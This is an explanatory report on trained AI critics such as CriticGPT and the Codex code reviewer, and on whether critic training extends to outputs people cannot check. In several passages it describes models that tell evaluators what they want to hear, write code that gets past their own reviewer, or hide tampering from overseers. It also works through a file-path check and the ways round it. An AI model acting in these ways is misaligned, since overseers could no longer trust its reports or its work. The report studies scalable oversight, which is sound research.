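# Do Trained AI Critics Still Work on Outputs Beyond Human Ability?

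## Trained critics and the kinds of flaw they must find

An AI critic is a language model that writes comments pointing out flaws in an answer to a question. The answer may be a computer program, a mathematical proof or a summary of a text, and it usually comes from another language model. Developers build critics because people who check language models' work miss flaws that a critic may notice.

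*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed paid reviewers at finding bugs that people had deliberately inserted into short programs. A company might likewise find that a critic catches more bugs than experienced reviewers do in short Python programs written by its language model. If, a year later, the model writes a whole storage service too large and intricate for any reviewer to check, a manager might propose letting the critic check it because it did better than the reviewers on the short programs.

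The critic learned its skill from people who judged its comments, and those people could judge only some kinds of flaw. Whether the skill extends to the other kinds is an open question. Making that question precise requires knowing how the training works and what people can do with each kind of flaw.

### How people train a model, and a critic

Developers shape language models' behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same question, and human raters record which are better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. Finally, they adjust the original model over many rounds towards higher-scoring answers. The method is practical because, as McAleese and colleagues note, a person can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily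 than they can write an ideal one.

The reward model learns what raters prefer, which matches what is correct only as far as the raters can tell. Suppose the model writes two versions of a program, one safe but clumsy, the other neat but unsafe. A rater who cannot see the difference in safety picks the neat one. The reward model learns to score neatness highly, and training then yields more programs that are neat and unsafe. Raters' random errors tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but when their errors consistently favour one kind of output, training pushes the model towards it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger as solutions that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws that exploit human biases. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives two examples of tasks where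 this problem should start to appear: finding every flaw in a large codebase and finding every flaw in a scientific paper. It adds that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, such as training a critic or having two models debate in front of a human judge. All of these methods require the help to be easier to judge than the work itself. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding it.

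A critic receives a question and an answer and returns a critique. CriticGPT attaches each comment in its critique to a quoted passage of the answer. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF. Their critic wrote several critiques of one answer, raters scored them, a reward model learned to predict the scores, and training pushed the critic towards critiques that scored well.

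In RLHF for critics, the rater's job is now to decide whether a critique is valid and helpful, which Saunders and colleagues treat as a separate task from answering a question or critiquing an answer. The rater can err by dismissing a correct comment or by accepting a false alarm, a report of a flaw that does not exist.

### One function and its holes

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set programmers a small task: write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses anything outside a directory named "/safedir". Such functions matter wherever a stranger chooses the file name. The stranger should get the report in the shared folder and not the password list elsewhere on the disk. McAleese and colleagues gave the same task to a GPT-4 model and printed its answer with CriticGPT's comments. Without its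 error handling, that answer amounts to this:

```python
import os

def get_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full_path)
```

`abspath` converts the requested path to a full path and resolves any "..", which means "go up one directory". A request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd" therefore becomes "/etc/passwd", and the function refuses it. An attacker can still get past this check in several ways.

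The function checks only whether the path's text begins with "/safedir", so it also opens "/safedir-old/salaries.txt", which is in a different directory. Anthropic made the same mistake in its Filesystem server, a program that gives an AI system access to chosen folders on a user's computer. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's account of the bug, gives the example of a user who allowed access to "/mnt/finance/data" and also exposed "/mnt/finance/data-archived".

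Symbolic links, which are entries in one directory that lead to a different place on the disk, can also get around the check. If someone puts a link to "/etc" inside the safe directory, a path through that link passes the check but opens a file elsewhere. According to the documentation of Python's *os.path*, `abspath` only normalises the text of a path and does not follow links. Anthropic's server had a link problem too. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, links inside allowed directories could lead to files outside them.

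A programmer can fix both holes by calling `realpath`, which follows links to the true address, and then comparing whole directories. A subtler problem remains, because the function checks the path before it opens the file. An attacker who replaces part of the path with a link between those two steps can still get the wrong file opened. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article on the Go programming language's blog, explains this flaw, which programmers call a time-of-check/time-of-use race.

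Perry and colleagues graded a solution as partially secure if it stopped either ".." or symbolic links but not both, and as insecure if it stopped neither. GPT-4's function would count as partially secure. Their scale does not name the sibling folder or the race, though its top grade could cover them because it requires a solution to have no security mistakes. Any list of known flaws can include only those its makers know about.

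### Five things people can or cannot do with a flaw

A person can *insert* a flaw. For example, a programmer could change `realpath` back to `abspath` in the repaired function. The function would still open every legitimate file and refuse the obvious attacks, but the programmer would know exactly what was wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs like this and describe each one as if they had caught it in code review. The description makes the bug a reference flaw, meaning a flaw known in advance, so a rater can check whether any critique identifies it. The `startswith` check in GPT-4's answer was a natural flaw, because the model produced it by itself and nobody had described it beforehand.

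A person can *find a flaw unaided*. A colleague who receives the spoiled function without a hint has to question every line and remember that `abspath` ignores symbolic links. Some people do this quickly. The researcher at Embrace The Red noticed the `startsWith` comparison in Anthropic's server during a quick review of the source code, and another researcher, Elad Beber, had already reported it. Other readers take the same line for a sensible precaution.

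A person can confirm a flaw once someone points it out. If a critic comments that "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" would pass the check, a rater who had never thought of sibling folders only needs to compare two strings. But the rest of the comment may still be wrong. CriticGPT's comment on this function correctly said that symbolic links and similar directory names could both get past the check, then suggested a proper directory comparison that kept the `abspath` addresses. That fix blocks sibling folders but not symbolic links. A rater who had just verified both flaws could easily have approved the fix too.

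A person can *confirm some flaws only with tools or further assistance*. Suppose the critic reports the race in the repaired function. Most raters won't be able to confirm it by reading the code, since the gap between check and opening may last microseconds and they may doubt that anyone could hit it. So the rater writes a test in which one program swaps a directory and a link back and forth as fast as it can, while another calls the function repeatedly until it returns a file from outside. A success confirms the report, but a failure is only weak evidence against it, because a better-timed attack might still work. The rater can also get help from a manual, a specialist, or another model that breaks the claim into steps.

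A harder case came in June 2025 from Python's own `tarfile` module, which unpacks archives and has a filter that should keep the unpacked files inside one directory. Python's security notice, *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*, disclosed that a malicious archive could get past the filter and write files elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) attributes the most serious bypass to a "realpath overflow". According to Python's documentation, `realpath` by default stops resolving a path at the first part that causes an error and appends the rest unchanged, so links can remain in the result. A reviewer told that a call to `realpath` is unsafe could reasonably doubt it, because the function exists to remove links, but an archive that writes a file outside the directory would remove that doubt.

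Finally, there are flaws that a person *cannot confirm at all*. The company's storage service illustrates these better than the small function does, because a patient expert can test most claims about a few lines of code. Suppose the service has millions of lines of code running across hundreds of machines, and must confine each customer to a separate directory. The critic reports that if one machine fails during an upgrade while another holds an outdated directory listing and a third is moving a folder, the service will give one customer's file to another customer. The engineers cannot reproduce the failure, and the explanation involves forty components, not all of which any one person understands. A second model gives them another explanation that they cannot follow. The report may be true, but a false alarm could be just as long and sound just as confident, so the engineers' verdict will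 depend on how persuasive the report is. It would help to have an oracle (a source of ground truth independent of the raters, such as a hidden test suite or a formal proof checker), but the company has none that covers this failure.

A flaw is confirmable if a rater can recognise it as real once a critic has pointed it out, even if the rater could not have found it alone. The *confirmation limit* is the boundary between the flaws that raters can confirm with the help available and those they cannot. The race in the file function is within this limit for a rater who can run code, but may be outside it for one who can only read code. With a faithful simulator of the storage service, raters might also be able to confirm the upgrade failure.

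### Why the abilities do not form a ladder

Someone who can insert a flaw can't necessarily find it. If the programmer who changed `realpath` to `abspath` reviewed the function a year later, among fifty others, she might well approve it, and so might her colleague, because a call to `abspath` followed by a directory comparison looks like careful code. She needed only one idea about one line to insert the bug, but a reviewer has to search every line for anything that could be wrong with it.

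Researchers use this difference. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberately hard-to-detect flaw and had others look for it. They then asked each writer whether the others had found the intended flaw. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to make sure an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts.

A person can insert a flaw that a rater may be unable to confirm. Suppose an engineer on the storage service deletes a line that makes one process wait for another, knowing from an old incident that the service fails without it. A rater who sees only the new code and an accurate comment that a wait is missing may be unable to tell whether the wait matters. The engineer might not be able to work it out from the code alone either. If she leaves a note, the rater can mark the comment as a hit, but would be relying on her note rather than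 on an understanding of the flaw.

Finding a flaw and confirming it are also different abilities. An experienced reviewer may correctly say that a piece of code looks wrong but never manage to show why.

### What makes an output superhuman

For oversight purposes, an output is superhuman when people cannot reliably judge whether it is correct. That depends on the task, the rater, and the rater's time and tools. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, and could run code and consult manuals. In a separate experiment on competition programming, contractors from the same pool had twenty minutes and could not run code. They might easily judge a program under the first set of conditions but fail to under the second, and neither set of conditions shows what a specialist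 could do with a month. In this report, "superhuman output" without further qualification means an answer that people cannot reliably judge even with ample time and their usual tools. Researchers can imitate that case by limiting raters' time or tools, but a flaw that a hurried contractor misses may still be an ordinary one.

The definition depends on whether people can judge an output, regardless of whether they could produce it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be beyond any person, but anyone with a calculator can check the factors by multiplying them together. Conversely, a mediocre model can produce a sprawling program that nobody can check.

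People can confirm some flaws even in a superhuman output. The storage service may contain a `startswith` check like the one in the small function, and an engineer who reads the critic's comment on it will confirm the flaw in a minute. Confirming a flaw takes one case in which the program fails, whereas judging the service correct means ruling out every such case. This difference also affects how people can measure a critic. Raters can estimate its precision, the share of its reports that describe real flaws, as long as the reports stay inside the confirmation limit. To calculate its recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports, someone must already know what the real flaws are. The manager has such a list for the short programs with inserted bugs but not for the storage service, where she would need to know the critic's recall before letting it replace her reviewers.

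## What CriticGPT and its successor achieved

McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs both to train CriticGPT and to test it, so they could measure how many known bugs it caught. About a year and a half later, OpenAI described a second critic, the code reviewer in its programming tool Codex. This critic comments on engineers' everyday work, where nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

### From an inserted bug to a ranking

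The code came from the questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, took the largest block of code and discarded the text around it. A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, a step that the researchers call tampering. Their illustration is a function that should return a list of n separate empty lists:

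```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # the model's answer

def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n                 # after tampering
```

Both versions return `[[], [], []]` when n is 3, but the tampered version returns three references to the same list, so an item added to the first list also appears in the other two. The contractor described the bug and ran an existing critic on the tampered code. If the critic detected the bug, the contractor tried a trickier one.

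The rule that the critic must miss each bug at least once in three attempts is a mild filter. If the attempts are independent, a bug that the critic catches 90% of the time still passes about 27% of the time, and one that it catches half the time passes about 88% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly, but they found that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for their own team. They updated the contractors' critic twice, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

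The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem" (a false alarm), how concise it was, and how good it was relative to the others. A critique that only complained about the name `n_lists` would miss the bug and count as a nitpick. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

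McAleese and colleagues also collected ratings on unmodified code. They describe tampered code as the large majority of their training data, although their published totals come to about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and 95% had no more than 660, roughly a page of code.

### The reward model, PPO and the search

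The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, using all their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their available compute allowed. They then used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, in steps small enough that no single batch could change the critic much.

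This produced a cautious critic. CriticGPT made fewer comments, but a larger share of them were right. On bugs in ordinary ChatGPT answers, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution and partly to the smaller amount of computing they used to fine-tune it.

They made up the difference with a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces CriticGPT to open a quotation from the code, so that the critic has to choose a passage and comment on it. The procedure samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each of them to go on to another quotation. After four rounds it has collected 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 critiques. It returns the one with the highest value of

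*reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.*

Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and quotes three passages, and another has a score of 1.7 and quotes five. A length bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the shorter critique ahead, 2.3 to 2.2, while a bonus of 0.2 puts the longer one ahead, 2.7 to 2.6. Raising the bonus therefore produces more real bugs and more false alarms without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would be best for people who label training data. Their default setting quotes four passages on average, and "CriticGPT" below means that version unless the text mentions the critic without search.

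### Why a known bug made the ratings usable

Suppose a rater is comparing two critiques of the tampered `n_lists`. One is that the lists are really one list, and the other is that the function mishandles negative numbers. If she has the contractor's description, she only has to match it against the two critiques. Without it, she has to check both claims, decide how much each one matters, and consider whether there is a worse problem that neither critique covers. Two careful raters could disagree at any of these steps.

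McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed significantly more often on whether a critique included the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most on a random sample of low-rated ChatGPT code, and agreed significantly more on code that had an inserted bug and a description of that bug.

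The researchers also trained a critic without any tampered code. It did much worse on both natural flaws and inserted bugs, and they suspect that disagreement between raters was the cause. When raters split evenly over two critiques, the reward model can't learn from the pair which is better, and what the raters do agree on may be a matter of style. PPO then optimizes for a poor target.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate it. Removing the tampered code took away the reference bugs, but it also left the critic with many answers that had no serious bug, which McAleese and colleagues list as a drawback of unmodified code. It may also have shrunk the training set. They evaluated these critics only with GPT-4 in place of human raters. Still, a large drop on both kinds of bug is good evidence that much of the critic's skill came from cases where someone already knew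 what the bug was.

### What the critic gained

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two collections of code. One contained inserted bugs kept out of the training data. The other contained natural flaws in answers that a ChatGPT rater had marked down, citing a clear problem. These "human-detected" bugs are easier to spot and less severe on average, as expected, since a person had already caught each one. In both tests, raters saw the original description of the bug, did not know who or what had written each critique, and never rated their own.

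On the inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the bugs, even though the contractors' reviews took fifty minutes. But ChatGPT, when only prompted for a critique, also caught many more bugs than the contractors, so the model had much of its advantage over people before any critic training.

After reading the contractors' reviews, the researchers concluded that the contractors had done worse mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they lacked some knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then because some bugs were difficult. Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug. CriticGPT's lead therefore partly reflects how much it wrote, and a reviewer with an incentive to list every suspicion might have closed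 some of the gap. However, the tampering procedure favoured the contractors, since it screened out bugs that a critic reliably caught but not bugs that people found easy.

The lead was smaller on human-detected bugs:

| Comparison | Win rate of the side named first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
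| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Each percentage is the share of paired comparisons between critiques of the same answer that a critic won, counting a tie as half a win, not the share of bugs it caught. The customary 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as the 69% intervals shown, but all three would still lie above 50%. The figures in the top and bottom rows are nearly identical, which has led to two correct versions of the headline result. McAleese and colleagues' abstract gives 63% for CriticGPT against people, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.

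CriticGPT raised many more false alarms and nitpicks than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In one published sample, it critiqued an encryption function that a participant in Perry and colleagues' study wrote. CriticGPT objected that the code ignores an authentication tag, which would show whether anyone had altered the message, and imports its library under a risky name. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a false alarm but do not say which, and a rater would need to know the library to tell.

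Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their edited reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than reviews that contractors wrote alone.

#### The thirtyfold estimate

McAleese and colleagues also asked how much larger a model would have to be to match the gains from the critic's training. They trained models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family and plotted how often each missed inserted bugs. They then extended the trend for ChatGPT, an extrapolation they call naive, and estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computing used for the initial training on text) to match the critic without search. The estimate covers only the kind of bug the critic had practised on, so it is weak evidence of how much the training helped with other kinds.

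#### The "flawless" answers

The most striking result outside code came from ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. The critic without search wrote one critique of each answer in a large subset. If the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these flagged answers, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. For comparison, second contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6%.

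These percentages have different denominators. The 24% excludes answers in which the critic found nothing wrong, and McAleese and colleagues do not report how many there were. If the critic flagged half of the answers, contractors confirmed serious problems in 12% of all answers. If it flagged a quarter, they confirmed problems in 6%, the same as a second look without a critic, though with three-quarters less reviewing. The comparison shows that flagged answers were more likely to get a poor second rating, but not that the critic quadrupled the number of flaws people found.

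The contractors who reviewed flagged answers had also just read arguments that those answers were flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a critic's false alarms, and there was no oracle here to catch such mistakes. The remaining 76% are just as hard to interpret, because they could include false alarms, trivial complaints and real flaws that the contractor could not confirm. The contractor's verdict would be the same for a false alarm as for an unconfirmed real flaw.

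Despite these reservations, the result is evidence that training on Python bugs carried over to other tasks, since contractors found hundreds of serious problems with the critic's help. In each case, a contractor accepted that the problem was real after the critic pointed it out.

### Where the critic fell short

#### It stopped reporting some kinds of error

For most of the project, the researchers mainly measured how often a critic caught inserted bugs. They found that the critic without search had improved over ChatGPT more on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones. It had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

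The ratings may explain this. When a contractor has inserted a shared-list bug, a comment on the shared list earns a high rating. A comment on another weakness, of a type that contractors seldom inserted, rarely matches a reference bug and may look like a nitpick. A critic that omits such comments therefore loses little reward in training. McAleese and colleagues don't break down the omitted types, so it is unclear whether they were trivial. But people had noticed the human-detected bugs without help, so the critic's reporting had narrowed even among problems well within people's ability to confirm.

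Training on inserted bugs still made the critic better overall at finding natural flaws that people had already found, though worse at reporting some of them. ChatGPT had received far more training than the critic, so the researchers built a version of ChatGPT with about as much training for comparison. Even without search, the critic had higher precision and recall than that version on human-detected bugs. Adding search improved results on both inserted and human-detected bugs.

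#### It gave no significant help on hard competition problems

In most of the study, raters decided whether a critique was right. For programming competition problems, test suites can determine whether a solution is correct. McAleese and colleagues collected difficult competition problems and had ChatGPT attempt each one repeatedly until they had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. A contractor then saw both solutions, each with one critique, and had twenty minutes to pick the one that passed without running any code.

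The researchers saw a small effect from the critiques, but it was not statistically significant. They report that the critics could not spot the bugs, so the weak result was at least partly due to the critics and not just to raters ignoring good advice.

They suspect an imbalance in computing. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the passing solution took a hundred attempts to produce, while the critic gets only one attempt to find what is wrong with the failing one. They did little to test this by giving the critic more computing, so it remains a guess. The critic was also an early version without the search, and competition problems differ from the everyday programming questions in its training data. Any of these could explain the result, and a stronger critic might well have done better. Still, the gains from the rest of the study did not show up in this part, which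 comes closest to the question of superhuman output because people struggled to judge the answers and the verdict did not depend on their judgment.

#### A simpler classifier did not reveal what it knew

A critic may detect a problem without reporting it. To measure how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues had proposed comparing the critic with a discriminator, a model that only classifies an answer as good or bad. If the discriminator identifies bad answers that the critic cannot explain, the model presumably contains knowledge that is missing from its critiques.

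McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell tampered code from untampered code, adding a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data to make them as accurate as possible. Small models struggled with the task, which was reassuring because it meant the inserted bugs left no obvious traces. But the discriminators' scores predicted poorly whether a critic would succeed. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to draw out a model's knowledge.

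The critics found bugs that a purpose-built classifier missed, which is a good result for them, but it also makes a critic harder to check without reference flaws. Even if the critic reports no problems in an answer and the discriminator classifies it as good, the answer may still contain a bug of the kind that discriminators miss with high confidence.

#### The tests covered short programs and local bugs

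In the study, the critic reviewed one short piece of code at a time and had no access to other files. The researchers did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, such as the upgrade failure in the storage service. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training data and therefore models, but did not train a model to test this. They also warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that even an expert with a critic's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex answer.

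### The Codex code reviewer

By 2025 OpenAI's models were writing changes to large existing programs, and the company trained a critic to review such changes. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes the critic, which OpenAI released that September. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which shows colleagues the altered lines (the diff) for comment before the change takes effect. The Codex reviewer also comments on pull requests. It compares the change with its stated purpose, reads the rest of the repository (the project's full set of files), and runs the code and its tests.

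*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account that December. It says that CriticGPT, which Maja Trębacz had also worked on, shaped the team's methods but was unsuitable for practical use. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved it further. Some of CriticGPT's limits thus came from what it could see and do, since it is hard for a model or a person to tell how one file affects another from that file alone.

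#### Precision before recall

CriticGPT's search could trade false alarms for more real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues chose to move the other way, because engineers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximise

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.*

Suppose that fixing a bug early saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If checking takes 50 minutes, the chance has to exceed 87.5%. If checking takes more than an hour, even a comment that is certainly correct is not worth posting. A reviewer that followed this rule would leave out many flaws that take a long time to confirm, unless they were serious enough to justify the effort. Trębacz and colleagues present the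 formula as a goal and do not claim that they used it as the training reward.

OpenAI uses a different checker from the deployed reviewer when training models to write code. The training checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, and it can use extra information about the task. It may also raise more false alarms, since no engineer has to read them. The deployed reviewer's lack of comments therefore reflects what OpenAI thought worth an engineer's attention, and may understate what the underlying model can detect.

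Evidence for the reviewer's precision comes partly from experienced engineers whom OpenAI asked to judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source programs. They rated fewer of the trained reviewer's comments as incorrect or unimportant. But Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title as the article *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code that they neither wrote nor maintain. Even with her own code, she several times thought that a comment by Codex was wrong and discovered only after about an hour of digging that it was right, so a hurried rater would have recorded those comments as false alarms.

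#### Comments that lead to changes

Once deployed, the reviewer can learn from what engineers do with its comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Its comments led the author to change the code 46% of the time on those pull requests, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

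The 46% and 53% do not measure precision or recall, because an engineer may ignore a correct comment if the problem seems minor, or accept a wrong one if the suggested edit looks harmless. The gap between the two figures could mean that the reviewer makes more mistakes on code written by Codex, that engineers take less care over code they did not write, or that Codex leaves behind different kinds of problem. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both sets of pull requests, but acknowledge that the sets are not directly comparable.

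Better evidence would be how often approved code later turned out to be broken, because broken code fails in use whether or not anyone believed the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer approved changes that later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures. Codex was also improving over the same period, which could explain the decrease.

#### Less time to think, and a borrowed answer key

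The article also describes a controlled test of recall. The researchers took comments by an earlier code reviewer on OpenAI's own programs, which people had verified, and used the problems they identified as reference flaws. They then varied how much computing the current reviewer could use for each review. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the severe problems. Additional computing mostly reduced false alarms.

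But recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. The researchers suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify in a different way. If so, that matters for the manager with the storage service, whose code all comes from a model. The lower recall also fits loosely with the results on competition problems, where a single critique did poorly against a solution found through many attempts, though nobody has shown that the two results have the same cause.

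The test cannot count flaws that nobody had identified, because an earlier reviewer had to notice each reference flaw and a person had to accept it. A reviewer could score perfectly and still miss everything that its predecessor missed. If it used a larger budget to find a new problem, the test could not give it credit, as Trębacz and colleagues point out.

The researchers raise a further difficulty that did not arise with the contractors' inserted bugs. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it might come to write code that gets past its own checks, perhaps without anyone intending it. They cannot measure this directly, so they compare the reviewer's useful comments on model-written code with those on human-written code. So far they see no serious weakening.

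#### Repository rules in 2026

OpenAI has since given engineers a way to share more of what they know with the reviewer. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a feature that lets a team write short rules for the reviewer and store them with the code. In Srikanth's example, renaming a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done` looks harmless, and the code still runs, but other programs that wait for the old name would stop receiving the notification. Engineers can write a rule to inform the reviewer that those programs exist.

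Srikanth tested the feature on known violations of such rules, mixed with safe changes that the reviewer should not flag. With the rules, the reviewer reported 98% of the required problems, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. The rules help with flaws that are invisible in the diff but obvious to anyone who knows the system's history, but engineers can't write a rule for a flaw that none of them understands. OpenAI still describes Codex as an additional reviewer, and Srikanth leaves the blocking of bad changes to tests and required approvals.

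## The argument that critic training stops at what people can confirm

A team can't write a rule about a flaw that nobody on it understands, and it has much the same trouble rewarding a critic for reporting one. From this difficulty comes an argument that a critic's results in training are no guide to how it will handle superhuman outputs:

1. Developers reward a critique for matching a reference flaw or for convincing a rater.
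2. The flaws that earn reward are therefore flaws that people can author or confirm.
3. On answers that contain only such flaws, a critic that reports every flaw earns the same reward as a critic that reports the flaws a rater would accept.
4. Superhuman outputs contain important flaws that people can neither author nor confirm.
5. So a critic's success in training does not show which of the two policies it has learned, although they lead to different critiques of superhuman outputs.

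People who build critics have raised parts of this argument. Saunders and colleagues concede that their approach does not help with a bad output when the model "cannot put into words what the problem is", and they suggest that this may be a core difficulty of alignment. In the 2023 podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked whether developers might accidentally train a critic to write "pseudo-critiques that sound good to us". Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and later co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, called this an important and valid concern, and one of the key things to figure out about scalable oversight.

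The first two premises describe CriticGPT's training well, since contractors inserted most of the bugs and rated the critiques. They fail if an oracle decides the reward, because a program can fail a hidden test for a reason that no rater understands. Having a model insert the bugs would not by itself make the premises false. Leike favours model-inserted flaws because they would resemble the mistakes AI systems make, but he proposes that people verify the reason the altered answer is worse. Any flaw that passes this check is one that people can confirm.

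The fourth premise could be false of a particular output. The storage service, for example, might be too intricate for anyone to judge and still have no serious flaw. The premise is more plausible of superhuman outputs in general, partly because developers may reward a model for answers in which its critic finds nothing wrong. The flaws that the critic reports should then become rarer, and the ones it does not report will make up a larger share of those that remain. In an appendix they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues describe a case where a model can produce good answers but cannot always explain why a worse one is worse. Training against critiques would then bring back RLHF's problem of answers that only look good.

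### Two policies with the same reward

Let *F* be the set of all flaws in an answer, and let *V* be the flaws in *F* that a rater can confirm. The argument compares two policies:

- **Full reporting:** report every flaw in *F*.
- **Acceptable reporting:** report every flaw in *V*.

The policies produce different critiques only when an answer has flaws that are in *F* but outside *V*.

Suppose the small file function's only flaws are the sibling folders, the symbolic links and the race condition. For a rater who can run code, all three are in *V*, and both policies report them. If the rater can only read code, acceptable reporting may leave out the race condition. Whether the policies differ for the same program therefore depends on the rater and their tools.

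*V* is larger than the set of flaws that people would report on their own. Saunders and colleagues say their critic, which learned by imitation, was unlikely to write anything that no labeller would have written. A critic trained on ratings can produce comments nobody would have thought of, but training reinforces only the ones that raters accept.

If *F* and *V* are the same in every training answer, the two policies produce identical critiques throughout training. They earn the same reward under any scoring rule, because a rule can only score what the critic writes. Changing the rule will not separate them until the training answers contain flaws outside *V*.

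The same holds for a developer who tries to infer the critic's policy from the results. Suppose she thinks, before training, that full reporting is three times as likely to emerge as acceptable reporting. If the critic then does very well, she can rule out many worse critics, such as one that comments at random, and be more confident that she has one of the two good ones. But both policies make that result equally likely, so the odds between them are still three to one, based entirely on her assumptions before training.

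Real critics do not follow either policy exactly. They miss some confirmable flaws and raise false alarms. A critic might also report half of the flaws outside *V*, or only those that resemble flaws inside it. The two policies are useful because they mark the extremes, and the training data do not determine where between them a critic falls.

These premises directly imply only that success in training is *no evidence* of transfer to flaws outside *V*, though they are often taken to prove more. A critic could still transfer perfectly well. The claim that transfer is *unlikely* is stronger, and requires some reason to expect training to produce acceptable reporting. The claim that training *actively discourages* transfer is stronger still, and requires the critic to lose reward for reporting true flaws.

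### The reporter in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a problem that closely parallels this ambiguity. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out plans they would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone.

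To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues propose training a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply training answers only for situations simple enough that they are sure what happened. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in situations where people are not sure.

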